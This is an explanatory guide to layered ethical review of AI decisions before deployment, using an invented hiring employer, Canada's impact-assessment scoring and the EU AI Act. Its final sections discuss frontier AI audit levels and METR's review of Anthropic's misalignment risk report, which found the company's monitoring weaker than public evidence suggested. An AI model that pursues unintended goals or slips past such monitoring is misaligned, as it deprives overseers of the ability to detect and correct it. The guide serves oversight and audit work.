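# How to design a layered ethical review of AI decisions before deployment

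## What is reviewed, and what the layers are

An ethical review of AI decisions examines an artificial intelligence system for social harm, bias and danger before its decisions affect people. An AI decision here is any output that changes what happens to someone, such as a rejected job application, a fraud flag on a benefit claim, or a payment that an AI agent (a program that takes actions through other software) sends to a supplier.

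"Checking AI decisions before deployment" can mean two things. In a *system review*, people examine the whole system before its release and again after it changes. They might discover that a hiring tool rejects applicants over fifty far more often than younger ones. A *decision check* tests one output before it takes effect. It might catch a single rejection caused by the software misreading the date on a diploma. An organisation that does only the system review can satisfy a governance framework and still, as Koch points out in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026), run an agent with no meaningful control over its individual actions.

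### An invented employer

In an invented example, an employer has far more applicants than its recruiters can read. Its AI system reads the applications and proposes 10,000 rejections a year. 500 of them should not be sent, because the stated reason is unfounded, the rejection is discriminatory, or the system used wrong data. The supplier could truthfully advertise that 95% of the system's rejections are sound, but without any checks, 500 people a year would still receive a rejection that should not have been sent.

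The two kinds of checking fit together like this:

```
Once per version:     system review → release decision
10,000 times a year:  proposed rejection → layer 1 → layer 2 → letter to applicant
                      (a hold at either layer → a recruiter decides)
Afterwards:           verdicts, appeals, complaints → next system review
```

A *layer* is one check in a series, and each check can stop or hold a decision that the others let through. Layer 1 might be a simple rule that compares the hiring model's reading of an application with the form the applicant filled in. Layer 2 might be another AI model that looks for reasons given by the hiring model that the application does not support. Reviewers examine these layers along with the hiring model because the employer deploys them together.

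The bottom line of the diagram matters because reviewers cannot foresee every problem. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) argues that tests before release can identify some kinds of failure but cannot fully show how a system will behave in a complicated social setting. It adds that developers often do not share, or do not understand, what goes on inside their systems, and that they have an incentive to release quickly. So a review done only once, two model versions ago, is weak evidence about the system now in use.

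### Which questions belong to which

The system review covers more than a review of individual outputs. *Catalog of General Ethical Requirements for AI Certification* (Corrêa and Mönig, 2024) groups the requirements for a system under six principles: fairness, privacy and data protection, safety and robustness, sustainability, transparency and explainability, and truthfulness. It also adds general requirements such as human oversight. Its only recommendation for a system in the European Union's "unacceptable risk" class is to terminate it, which checking individual outputs cannot accomplish.

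Much of that list cannot become a test of one output, and fairness shows why. *The Social Responsibility Stack* (2025) includes the example of a credit-scoring model whose false-negative rates differ between socioeconomic groups. One safeguard is a ceiling on the difference between any two groups *i* and *j*:

$$\left|\text{FNR}_i - \text{FNR}_j\right| \le \epsilon$$

Here FNR, the false-negative rate, is the share of creditworthy applicants in a group whom the model refuses, and ε is the largest gap the designers will accept. The rate can only be computed over many applications, and someone has to find out somehow which of the refused applicants would have repaid. The same example has "uncertainty gates" for borderline or high-risk cases. These work on one application at a time and do nearly what the employer's layers do when they hold a rejection.

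Under Koch's rubric, a requirement suits a check at the moment of action if the relevant facts are observable beforehand, the rule is precise, an interruption is tolerable, and a later review would come too late. His worked case is an AI agent that buys supplies for a company. The rule "Purchases above EUR 5,000 require human approval" (an illustrative threshold) easily meets these conditions. The requirement that supplier rankings stay fair, explainable and contestable does not, so Koch assigns it to the design of the ranking, periodic audits and human review of exceptions. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) proposes a similar test and concludes that a rule nobody can decide clearly, or in time, has often been put in the wrong place. Koch's method has only one worked case and has not been tried on a working system, but the reasoning applies to hiring with little adjustment.

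Among the employer's 500 bad rejections, those based on wrong data are good candidates for a decision check, because a rule can compare two records. Discriminatory rejections are harder to catch, because each of fifty rejections may look defensible on its own even when together they show that the system marks down graduates of women's colleges. A layer that sees one application at a time is unlikely to find that pattern, so the system review has to find it.

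### Misses, false alarms and holds

Two rates describe how well a check works. The *miss rate* is the share of unacceptable decisions that it lets through. The *false alarm rate* is the share of acceptable decisions that it stops or holds. Suppose one of the employer's checks catches 400 of the 500 bad rejections and 950 of the 9,500 good ones. Its miss rate is 100/500, or 20%, and its false alarm rate is 950/9,500, or 10%.

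Neither rate means much alone, because a check can get a miss rate of zero by holding everything, or a false alarm rate of zero by holding nothing. The denominators matter too. After this check, 8,650 rejections go straight out, made up of the 100 misses and 8,550 acceptable ones. The employer could truthfully say that 98.8% of them are sound, even though the check missed one bad rejection in five.

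False alarms are a problem too. Of the 1,350 rejections the check flags, 950 are fine, so a recruiter who reviews them will agree with the system about seven times in ten. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safeguards for AI agents, describes the same trade-off: stricter rules reduce the risk of catastrophe but may block harmless unusual cases, and human approval adds cost and delay.

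A *hold* is a verdict that sends a decision to a person instead of allowing or blocking it. It is the natural verdict when the evidence is unclear, but the person still has to decide, and people who supervise AI systems tend to trust them more than they should. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists this tendency among the limits of human oversight. If a check holds a bad rejection and the recruiter then sends it anyway, the applicant is no better off. The employer should therefore also track the *joint miss rate*, the share of unacceptable decisions that get past every layer, and count the recruiter as a layer.

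All these rates assume that someone knows which 500 rejections are bad, which is easy in an invented example. A real employer has to estimate this, usually by having people carefully re-examine a sample.

### Where the practice comes from

The power to reject a project before it begins comes from research ethics committees. Their founding codes were written in response to medical abuses: the Nuremberg Code followed the 1947 trial of Nazi doctors, and the US Belmont Report of 1979 followed, among other cases, the Tuskegee study, in which researchers deceived Black men with syphilis and withheld treatment. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Looking before we leap* (2022) traces how the committees acquired their role. A 1974 US law required their approval for human-subjects research funded by the federal health department, and in 1975 the World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki made independent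 committees responsible for judging risk.

A research ethics committee protects the subjects of a study, a much smaller group than the people a finished system may affect. Under US rules, review boards should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the research, as Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues note in *ESR* (2021). Work on public datasets is often exempt from review. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that once a committee has approved a project, it usually makes no further checks.

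SACHRP's *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022), a recommendation from a committee that advises the US health department, found that the regulations mostly do not address risks to bystanders, such as a participant's family. It found that many boards consider those risks anyway, and urged boards to do so. But it acknowledged that research on data that identifies nobody is outside the boards' authority, even though the findings can harm whole communities. The employer's rejected applicants are not subjects of any study, so a board of this type might never see the system.

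Bernstein and colleagues built a review at Stanford University that required researchers applying to a large AI funding programme to go through a panel's questions about risks to society before they received any money. The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year, and 58% of the researchers who responded to a survey said that it had influenced their project's design. These self-reports about research plans are decent evidence that a review with control over money can change projects early, but little evidence of whether it prevents harm later. Companies' own AI review boards are also committees, though the Alan Turing Institute's *Internal Review Boards* warns that their recommendations can be ignored if they have weak authority.

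Environmental impact assessment, which US law first required in 1970, contributed the practice of comparing a project with its alternatives, including not building it. It also gave outsiders a formal chance to object. Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* (2021) describes Anadarko Petroleum's 2014 plan to put dozens of gas wells on federal land in Wyoming. The company's consultants compared the plan with a smaller one and with building nothing. The Bureau of Land Management, which could refuse the permit, published the assessment and took comments from anyone. For an employer, the equivalent of considering not building would be to ask whether it needs automatic rejections at all.

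*A relationship and not a thing* (2022) concludes from environmental assessments that who must answer to whom matters more than what an assessment must contain. Those assessments came to cover the unequal burden on poorer and minority communities partly because people used their procedural rights to challenge assessments that left it out.

Human-rights impact assessment added interviews with the people whose rights are at stake. Its structure is weaker, though, because the company commissions the assessment, often after the damage is done, and then decides which findings to act on. Nike did this following allegations of child labour in its supply chain. Data & Society expects the same weakness in many proposals for assessing algorithms.

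Any impact assessment is also difficult to apply to AI because the impacts assessors measure differ from the harms people suffer. In Data & Society's hiring example, the impact might be a difference in error rates between men and women, while the harm is unfair exclusion from a job. An assessor can measure that difference correctly and still overlook much of the harm, and no list of impacts is ever complete.

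The idea of using layers comes from safety engineering. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) dates the discipline to around the Second World War, when military operators recognised that many losses came from avoidable flaws in design and human factors. Its best-known idea relevant here is defence in depth, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as several independent and overlapping layers, so that if one fails, others still work. It is usually pictured as a stack of Swiss cheese slices, each with holes in different places. Vaccines, masks and hand-washing protect against infection in this way, though none is fully effective alone.

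The report adds that defence in depth mainly addresses accidents, malfunctions and malicious use, and may do less about risks that spread through society as a whole. Barriers against failure also don't prevent harm from a system that works exactly as its designers specified. Data & Society's example is facial recognition, which can deter people from joining a protest however accurate it is. Similarly, if the invented employer told its system to reject anyone with a two-year gap in employment, the system would reject people who had taken that time to care for a sick parent, even though no component had failed.

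Some safety methods partly meet this need. One is System Theoretic Process Analysis, which starts from the losses that matter to the people involved and then examines how the parts of a system control one another. Rismani and colleagues presented it and a second method to 30 practitioners at six companies. The interviews suggested that such methods would give social and ethical risk assessment a structure it lacks, but would be hard to fit into the pace of the industry. The practitioners had only just been shown the methods, so their first impressions don't show how well the methods work.

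### What the layers need

Whether several layers of review are worth the effort depends largely on three properties. The first is *independence*, which has two senses, and a review needs both. Errors are independent when a miss by one check does not make a miss by another more likely. If errors are not independent, several layers may be worth little more than one. Reviewers are independent when they do not rely on the people behind the system for their pay, career, information or permission to publish. A reviewer who does rely on them has a reason to keep quiet about problems that would justify delaying the release.

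*Comprehensiveness* is the extent to which the harms that matter have checks that could find them. If the employer never thought about applicants with disabilities, a rejection that wrongs one of them can pass every layer even when all the measured miss rates are low.

*Robustness to corrupted data* means the checks still work when data is wrong, missing, mislabelled, leaked or deliberately altered. Without it, a recruiter who checks a rejection against the same faulty record the system used will not find the error.

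## Deciding what to review and listing the harms to look for

The first step is to sort AI systems by how much review they need, because an organisation that gave every system a full review would soon run out of reviewers. A light review might be a short questionnaire, with someone outside the project checking the answers. A full review adds outside experts, interviews with the people affected, tests for bias and safety, and a trial on real cases. Wrongly giving a system a light review is hard to undo, because the system may never reach anyone who would notice the mistake.

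Some owners leave a system out of the sorting because they say it only assists a person. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the rules for federal departments cover any system that gives an official a score, summary or recommendation about someone, even if the official makes the final decision. It lists AI résumé screening as an example. The rules also cover pilots once their outputs affect real people, but they exempt clerical steps, such as checking that an applicant has filled in every mandatory field.

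By this standard, the invented employer's layer 1, which only compares two records, might be exempt if it stood alone, but the hiring model would not be. The Canadian rules do not bind the employer because it is a private company, but anyone may reuse the questionnaire that comes with them.

### Canada's scored questionnaire

The *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* comes from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, the department that oversees how the federal government is run. Its May 2026 version has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. The questions about data are worth up to 55 points, slightly more than the 52 for those about the impact on people. The risk score determines which of four levels the system falls into, based on its percentage of the maximum.

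A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points may deduct 15% from its risk score. The deduction changes a system's level only if its score is just above a boundary between levels. For example, a system at 29% drops to 24.7% and moves from Level II to Level I, while one at 40% drops to 34% and stays at Level II.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* attaches duties to each level. These were some of the main ones in its 2023 text:

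| Level | Risk score | Expert review before launch | Final decision | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: little or no impact | 0–25% | None | System may decide alone | None |
| II: moderate | 26–50% | At least one expert | System may decide alone | None |
| III: high | 51–75% | At least one expert | A person | The department's top official |
| IV: very high | 76–100% | At least two experts | A person | Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

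From Level II upwards, departments also had to tell people that an automated system was involved. The government amended the directive in June 2025, partly to strengthen senior officials' accountability, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. Anyone who has to comply should therefore use the current appendix.

### How one hiring tool reached Level I

The Treasury Board Secretariat used the questionnaire to assess a hiring pilot it planned to run with about 350 candidates. The pilot would use Knockri, software that transcribes recorded interview answers and scores them against a list of desired behaviours. The secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* list every answer its staff gave and the points for each. The pilot received 33 risk points and 37 mitigation points. The deduction for mitigation lowered the risk score to 28, which put the pilot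 in Level I.

With one fewer mitigation point, the pilot would have needed an outside expert's review. An earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had maximums of 126 risk points and 46 mitigation points, so 33 risk points is 26.2%, which is Level II, and 28 is 22.2%, which is Level I. The deduction required 36.8 mitigation points. Several mitigation questions were worth one point each, including whether users of the system had a way to give feedback.

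Some of the answers are debatable. The staff answered that the system would not use personal information as input, although the input was recordings of candidates speaking, which the privacy section of the same document calls personal information. The staff also expected little or no effect on anyone's economic interests, partly because the number of job openings stays the same however candidates are selected. That is true, but getting one of those openings matters a great deal to a candidate.

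As safeguards, a human resources adviser was to review every candidate in the pilot, and candidates could ask for an in-person assessment instead. Level I may have been a reasonable result, but the rules didn't require an outsider to check it. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, expert reviewers should start by validating the answers and confirming the level, but this review is compulsory only from Level II. A department whose answers understate the system's impact can therefore avoid the review that could have corrected them.

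Self-classification can lead to this even when nobody is dishonest. A team that wants to launch will tend to pick the milder of two defensible answers, and a few such choices can change the level. The problem gets worse when departments follow the tool's instruction to choose the lowest-scoring option if they do not know an answer. A team that never looked for barriers to disabled applicants can then score lower than a team that looked and found some.

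An organisation that borrows the questionnaire should instead give unknown answers the highest score. It should also treat any system just below a boundary as if it were above it, and have someone outside the project check a sample of the low-scoring systems.

### The European Union's list

The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems mainly by their purpose. It bans some uses, places heavy duties on "high-risk" ones and requires transparency in certain others. The high-risk list includes hiring, with an entry covering systems intended "to analyse and filter job applications" (cited in Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026, *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*).

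The provider of such a system, usually the company that sells it, must manage the system's risks, control the quality of its data, document it and keep records. The provider must also give customers enough information to use the system properly, make human oversight possible, and ensure accuracy and security. Some organisations that use high-risk systems must separately assess the effects on fundamental rights.

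Many hiring products are now built on another company's language model. Punzi and colleagues explain that the seller of the hiring product remains responsible for compliance but may not be able to get the technical information needed to show it. An employer should ask the seller about this before signing a contract.

A list leaves less room for generous answers than a score does, but still some. Article 6 of the Act lets a provider conclude that a listed system is not high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a person's assessment. The provider makes and documents this judgement itself, much as some employers have decided that a hiring law does not cover their tool. The exception never applies to a system that profiles people.

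The Act entered into force in August 2024 and originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the duties on listed uses such as hiring. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest. For AI built into regulated products, such as machinery, the proposed limit was 2 August 2028. An employer should check the current text of the Act to see which date applies, but it should begin its review before then because discrimination law already covers its hiring.

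### The invented employer under both schemes

The Knockri pilot's 33 points are a useful starting point for scoring the employer. The employer's system also uses a supplier's secret algorithm and training data, and also connects to other software. The employer can subtract up to 4 points because it collects the applications itself, which leaves 29. Five of its answers should be higher than the pilot's:

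- Rejections can go out without a person seeing them, whereas the pilot only supported a person's decision.
- Job applications are personal information.
- Assessing them requires judgement.
- Losing a job opportunity can affect someone for months.
- The effect on an applicant's economic interests is at least moderate.

If each of these adds just one point, the total is 34, or 27% of the older maximum of 126, which is Level II. The true figure is probably well above this, because a "yes" to some of the pilot's other questions added 3 or 4 points. The employer has also not yet done the testing and consultation that would earn it the deduction.

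At Level II, an outside expert would have to examine the system, but thousands of rejections could still go out without a recruiter reading them. Under the EU list, the system is high-risk, without any arithmetic, because it filters job applications. The exception for minor tasks does not apply because the system evaluates individual people's working lives.

The employer should therefore do a full review. Other organisations can combine the two methods by using a list of uses to set the minimum level of review and a score only to raise it, so that optimistic answers can't move a hiring system into light review.

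### Changes that should reopen a review

Canadian departments complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again just before launch. After that, they must update it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. Under the Government of Canada's scope guide, changes that call for a new assessment include better analytical capabilities, a different population, and use in another service. Security patches, routine maintenance and a move to new servers do not require one, and neither does retraining a model unless it significantly affects how the system works.

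That last exemption is reasonable, but a team cannot know that retraining made little difference until it has compared the two versions. The same is true of a *change of model*, which a supplier may make with little notice, and of a change to the *prompt*, the written instructions a language model receives with each application. A prompt edit that takes a minute and feels like maintenance can change who is rejected. For example, if someone adds "prefer candidates with steady employment", the system may start rejecting carers with gaps in their employment.

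The employer could keep 1,000 old applications and run them through both versions. Even if each version rejects 600 of them, the new one might reject 40 applicants who used to pass and accept 40 who used to fail. A reviewer should read those 80 applications. If the newly rejected people have something in common, or the system is giving a new kind of reason, the full review should reopen.

A change in the system's *permissions*, its *users* or the people it judges should reopen the review, whatever this comparison shows. Permissions change if the employer lets the system send rejections that it previously only drafted, or gives it access to applicants' social media. If the employer tested the system on warehouse jobs and now wants to use it for nurses, the 1,000 old applications are the wrong ones to test it on. If line managers take over from trained recruiters, the applications may be the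 same, but different people are handling the holds.

Even without such changes, reviews need a scheduled date, because applicants and the job market change. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat suggests more frequent updates for systems that affect many people, operate in a fast-changing environment or fall in Level III or IV.

### Building a table of harms

Once a system is due for a full review, the reviewers need a list of harms to look for, and no single list is enough. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) notes that the many taxonomies of harm from generative AI differ in scope and detail, and that none is widely accepted.

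The one they chose, published by Solaiman and colleagues in 2023, has seven dimensions that evaluators can often examine before anyone has decided how a model will be used:

- bias and stereotypes
- sensitive content, such as hate speech
- unequal performance across groups
- environmental costs
- privacy
- financial costs
- the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content

The taxonomy's second level covers effects on people and society, such as inequality, loss of trust and the concentration of authority. These effects depend on how people use the system. Much of what could go wrong at the employer is at this level, so a review that covered only the first seven would miss it.

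Questionnaires can also suggest harms to look for. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) include a question about whether any of the system's variables could stand in for a protected characteristic, as the name of a women's college can stand in for sex. They also include one about how badly the system could affect someone by wrongly overlooking them.

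Reviewers can then follow a job application through the system. Punzi and colleagues divide AI-assisted screening into five stages: extracting information from the CV, turning it into numbers, scoring it, making a shortlist, and the final human decision. At each stage, reviewers can ask who gets hurt if it goes wrong or even if it works as designed.

They should put the results in a table with one row per harm. The employer's might begin like this:

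| Harm | Who is affected | Check that could find it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| System misreads a date or qualification | Applicants with foreign diplomas or unusual CV layouts | Compare its reading with the application form | 200 applications compared, only 3 with foreign diplomas |
| System rejects one group more often | Older applicants, women, ethnic minorities | Compare rejection rates over many applications | Supplier's figures for sex, none for age |
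| Stated reason is unfounded | Anyone rejected | Layer 2, plus recruiters re-reading a sample | Layer 2 tested on the supplier's examples only |
| Online form does not work with a screen reader | Blind applicants | Trial with blind users | None |
| Supplier keeps applications and reuses them | All applicants, including those hired | Inspect the contract and where the data goes | Contract read, data flows not inspected |
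| People hear about the system and do not apply | People who never appear in the data | Interviews with job centres and community groups | None |
| Holds arrive faster than recruiters can read them | Recruiters, and applicants whose cases they rush | Time recruiters on realistic batches | None |

The last column should contain results, not plans, so "Bias testing scheduled for March" counts as "none". The column also shows when a check exists but did not adequately cover the group in question. In the first row, only three of the 200 comparisons involved a foreign diploma, so they provide little evidence about that group.

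Some harms in the table can't be found by checking individual decisions. For example, if someone never applied, there is no rejection to inspect. Without a table, reviewers tend to overlook these harms because they are busy with the ones that already have a test.

### Why available benchmarks leave gaps

A quicker way to list harms is to write down the ones that benchmarks (standard datasets with a scoring method) already measure. But this list mostly reflects what researchers have found easy to measure and what companies have wanted to know. One developer told Reuel and colleagues that sensitive content gets more attention because it is easier to define and measure than other social impacts. Another interviewee said that companies focus on toxic outputs because they worry about their reputations, and that bias and unequal performance are less closely tied to that worry.

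Reuel and colleagues measured how uneven the reporting is in a study that appeared in 2026 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. They collected 186 reports that developers published when releasing models and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. They scored these on the seven dimensions: 0 for no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results with little explanation of the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the evaluation properly. They also interviewed ten people at organisations that develop models.

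Developers' own reports averaged 0.77, and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64. Some of this gap probably comes from how the researchers found their sources. They searched for third-party evaluations on these topics, but scored developers' release reports on all seven dimensions, whether or not the reports mentioned them. Still, an average of 0.77 means the typical entry in a developer's report is between nothing and a vague mention.

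Only about 15 of the 186 developers' reports (8.06%) included anything on the labour of people who label data and moderate content. Outsiders did not fill this gap, because it is hard for them to find out how many workers a company used or what it paid them unless the company discloses it. The same is true, to a lesser extent, of energy use.

Reporting on the environment and on bias has also declined. The average environmental score fell from 2.25 for the four models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for the eleven released in the third quarter of 2025. One developer explained that "the environment has become a touchy subject". Meta reported bias evaluations in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its most recent release in the study. The decline in bias reporting is less steady, though, as the average score fell to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025 and then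 rose to 1.09 in the third.

The study scored how fully evaluations were reported, not how good they were. A developer may have tested carefully and published nothing, and a report that scores 3 may describe a poor test in great detail. The interview sample was also small and included few people from outside Europe and North America. The figures therefore can't be used to judge which models are safer, but they do show that a reviewer who copies the headings of a supplier's report will miss whatever that report leaves out.

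Even an excellent report on a language model would leave most of the employer's table empty. For example, it might show that the model rarely produces stereotypes about older people without showing whether the hiring system rejects older applicants more often, because that also depends on the prompt, the jobs and who applies. The employer should fill in the empty rows itself, and ask the supplier for the facts that only the supplier or the model's developer has.

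### Estimating what nobody found

A table cannot show which rows are missing, but two teams working separately can give a rough idea. Suppose team A finds 30 problems with the employer's system, team B finds 24, and 12 of the problems are found by both. Together they have found 30 + 24 − 12 = 42 different problems.

Team B found 12 of team A's 30 problems, or 40%. If it is equally good at finding the problems that team A missed, then its 24 problems are about 40% of all there are, which makes 60. In general, if the teams find *a* and *b* problems and *m* of them are the same, the estimated total is:

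$$N \approx \frac{a \times b}{m} = \frac{30 \times 24}{12} = 60$$

That leaves 60 − 42 = 18 problems that neither team has seen. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then count how many fish in the next catch are marked.

The method assumes that all problems are equally easy to find, which is rarely true. Problems so obvious that any competent team will spot them increase the overlap and make the teams look more thorough than they are. Suppose 8 of the 12 shared problems were obvious. Without those, team A found 22 problems and team B found 16, with only 4 in common. The estimate for the harder problems is then 22 × 16 / 4 = 88. Adding back the 8 obvious ones gives 96, so 54 are still unseen instead of 18.

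The estimate will also be too low when the teams think alike. Two teams of engineers with the same checklist will find many of the same bugs, and may both overlook the applicant who cannot use the online form. Because their findings overlap so much, they would seem to have found nearly everything. The estimate can also be too high, for example if one team examines the data and the other the letters, because they then have little chance of finding the same problems.

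The teams should therefore review the whole system without talking to each other, and agree only afterwards on which findings count as the same. If they count 10 matches instead of 12, the estimated total rises from 60 to 72. Because teams often share blind spots, the employer should usually treat the estimate of 18 unseen problems as a minimum. The estimate also doesn't measure how serious the problems are, and one rule that rejects every carer would matter more than eighteen badly worded letters.

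If the estimate is high, asking the same two teams to search again may mostly reveal more of the kinds of problems they already find well. A third team with different experience, such as disabled jobseekers or recruiters who have handled complaints, is more likely to find problems the first two could not see.

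## Choosing reviewers and keeping them independent

The people who built an AI system usually know it best, but they often have the most to lose if a review delays its release. Outsiders have less at stake, but they know less about the system and often depend on the company for information. The table shows the usual arrangements for five kinds of reviewer, though a contract or law can change most of these arrangements.

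| Reviewer | Who appoints them | Who pays | What they may see | Can they stop a release? | Can they publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team that built the system | Project manager | The company, often from the project's budget | Everything | They can raise a problem, but a delay counts against them | No |
| Separate internal team | Senior management | The company | Most records, if management tells staff to cooperate | Only if management has given them that power | Rarely |
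| Internal ethics board | Chief executive or directors | The company | What staff bring to it and what it asks for | Usually it only advises | Rarely |
| Paid outside auditor | The company | The company | What the contract lists | Only if a contract or law makes release depend on the audit | If the contract allows it |
| Government body | The government | Taxpayers, or fees from industry | What the law lets it demand | Only if the law says so | Usually, apart from trade secrets |

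The team that builds the system should review it first because they can fix many problems the same day, but others should review it too. The developer who added "prefer candidates with steady employment" to the employer's prompt knows what she meant and may not notice that the instruction also excludes carers.

A separate internal team would read that prompt with fresh eyes, but its members work for the same executives as the builders. In 2022 Twitter dismissed several members of its ethical AI team, which more or less shut the team down. Such a team is safer if it reports to the company's board of directors instead of the executive who wants the launch.

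A company can't fire an outside auditor's staff, but it can hire a more lenient firm the next year. Government reviewers don't risk being replaced this way, but they have only the powers the law gives them and may struggle to recruit technical experts on public salaries. Some governments require companies to hire an outside auditor, as New York City does for bias audits of hiring tools.

The invented employer could combine several of these. After the builders have tested the system, a lawyer and a data analyst from outside the recruitment department could examine it, followed by a paid outside expert whose contract the directors sign. All of them will need to look inside the supplier's product, and the supplier has little reason to agree after the sale. The employer should write the reviewers' access into the purchase contract.

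### Designing an ethics board

A company that sets up an ethics board has to decide what the board is responsible for, what legal form it takes, who sits on it, how it makes decisions and what resources it gets.

An ethics board's responsibilities can range from advising the company's directors to examining every release. Some ethics boards interpret the company's ethical principles, and a few choose some of its directors. A board with a vague duty to advise on "responsible AI" might go years without examining a system, so a company that wants its ethics board to review releases should put that in the board's charter.

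*Legal form* affects both what the board hears and how easily the company can ignore it. An internal board hears news sooner because its members know the staff, but executives can close it at any time. A separate legal body is harder to close, and the company can agree by contract to follow its decisions. If the company breaks that contract, however, a court will usually order it to pay compensation rather than to follow the board's decisions.

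Rights attached to shares are stronger. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, gave a trust a special class of shares that lets the trust elect some of the company's directors.

Google's best-known attempt at external ethics review failed over its membership. In March 2019 the company announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. Its members included Kay Coles James, the president of a conservative think tank, and Dyan Gibbens, the head of a drone company. Google employees petitioned against the appointments, and another member, Alessandro Acquisti, resigned publicly. Google closed the council about a week after announcing it, before it had reviewed anything.

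Google had chosen the members itself. A committee that spent a few months finding candidates and asking staff about them might have discovered the objections while they were still easy to deal with. After the first appointments, a board is more independent if it chooses its own new members and the company can't remove anyone for an unwelcome decision.

A board's decision-making rules can prevent it from acting. If only the company can call a meeting, the board may not meet when the company has something to hide. If every decision needs a large majority, two or three cautious members can block any criticism.

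*Resources* include time, money and information. Axon, which makes Tasers, paid its ethics board members $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended. The board held two formal meetings a year, which isn't enough time to review a system that changes every month. In 2022 Axon announced plans for Taser-carrying drones in schools without consulting the board, and nine of its eleven members resigned.

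Meta pays for its Oversight Board, which makes binding decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram, through a trust that it funds several years in advance. This makes it harder for Meta to punish an unwelcome ruling by cutting the budget. A board also needs ways to get information that managers haven't selected, such as the right to interview employees, because a manager can hide an important page in a 400-page file.

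### How much an auditor takes on trust

An outside audit may consist of three weeks of testing or several years of access to everything, and the word "audited" covers both. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four "AI Assurance Levels" for the companies that build the most capable models. Each level requires the auditor to take less on trust than the one before. They gave the feasibility dates in January 2026 and describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

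| Level | Typical length | What the auditor examines | What the auditor still takes on trust | Feasible | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | One system, mostly from outside, and a few internal documents | Most of what the company says, including that staff follow its written policies | Already | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2: moderate | Months | Several systems in more depth, samples of logs, records of decisions, staff interviews | That the samples are typical and nobody is actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026, with investment | $1 million or more |
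| 3: high | Several years | Any system, process or decision | That the monitoring tools work and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Also the computer hardware, with unannounced inspections | That nobody has invented a completely new way to evade the checks | Possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

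The levels can't be applied directly to an employer, but an auditor still has to decide how far to trust what the employer says. Suppose the employer tells its auditor that recruiters read every rejection that a layer holds. An auditor following the Level 1 approach would probably record that claim. At Level 2, she would ask for the software's logs and might find that the median recruiter spent six seconds on each rejection.

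Even a careful audit can mislead people about a company as a whole if it covers only part of what the company does. Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor may examine a well-behaved flagship product while the company runs a riskier version internally, or may test settings that the company changes a week later. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and to withdraw the finding automatically when an important assumption no longer holds.

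Their proposals for keeping auditors independent also grow stricter with the level:

- Auditors disclose their financial relationships with the company.
- Standard terms of engagement make it harder for companies to shop around for a friendly auditor.
- People who move between the company and the auditor, in either direction, wait through a cooling-off period.
- From Level 2, an auditor should not depend on one client for most of its income.
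- From Level 3, the money must come from someone other than the company under audit.

They also say that auditors should count an unjustified refusal of access against the company, as financial auditors do. This rule is useful at any level because without it a company can gain by hiding its worst records.

Payment is the hardest part to fix, and Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternatives. Companies could, for example, pay into a shared fund that assigns the auditors. Several of the paper's many authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, so they have an interest in a larger market for audits. However, stricter payment rules would constrain those organisations too.

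### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic publishes reports arguing that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It released an early one, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), with a review by its own staff and another by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend, is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed throughout the company's models. It also argues that safeguards would probably limit the harm from any misalignment in most of the situations it considered. The report includes a review of this assessment written by Claude, which is far from an independent reviewer because Anthropic developed it.

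*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's view in October. The reviewers relied solely on the internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments.

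METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. But its main reason was that the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, which becomes less reassuring as models become more capable. It put less weight on the company's safeguards and alignment training.

Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. After seeing some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the public version alone would therefore have trusted the monitoring too much.

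This review doesn't fit neatly into the four levels. METR saw internal material that a Level 1 auditor might not get, but it did none of the testing that Level 1 requires.

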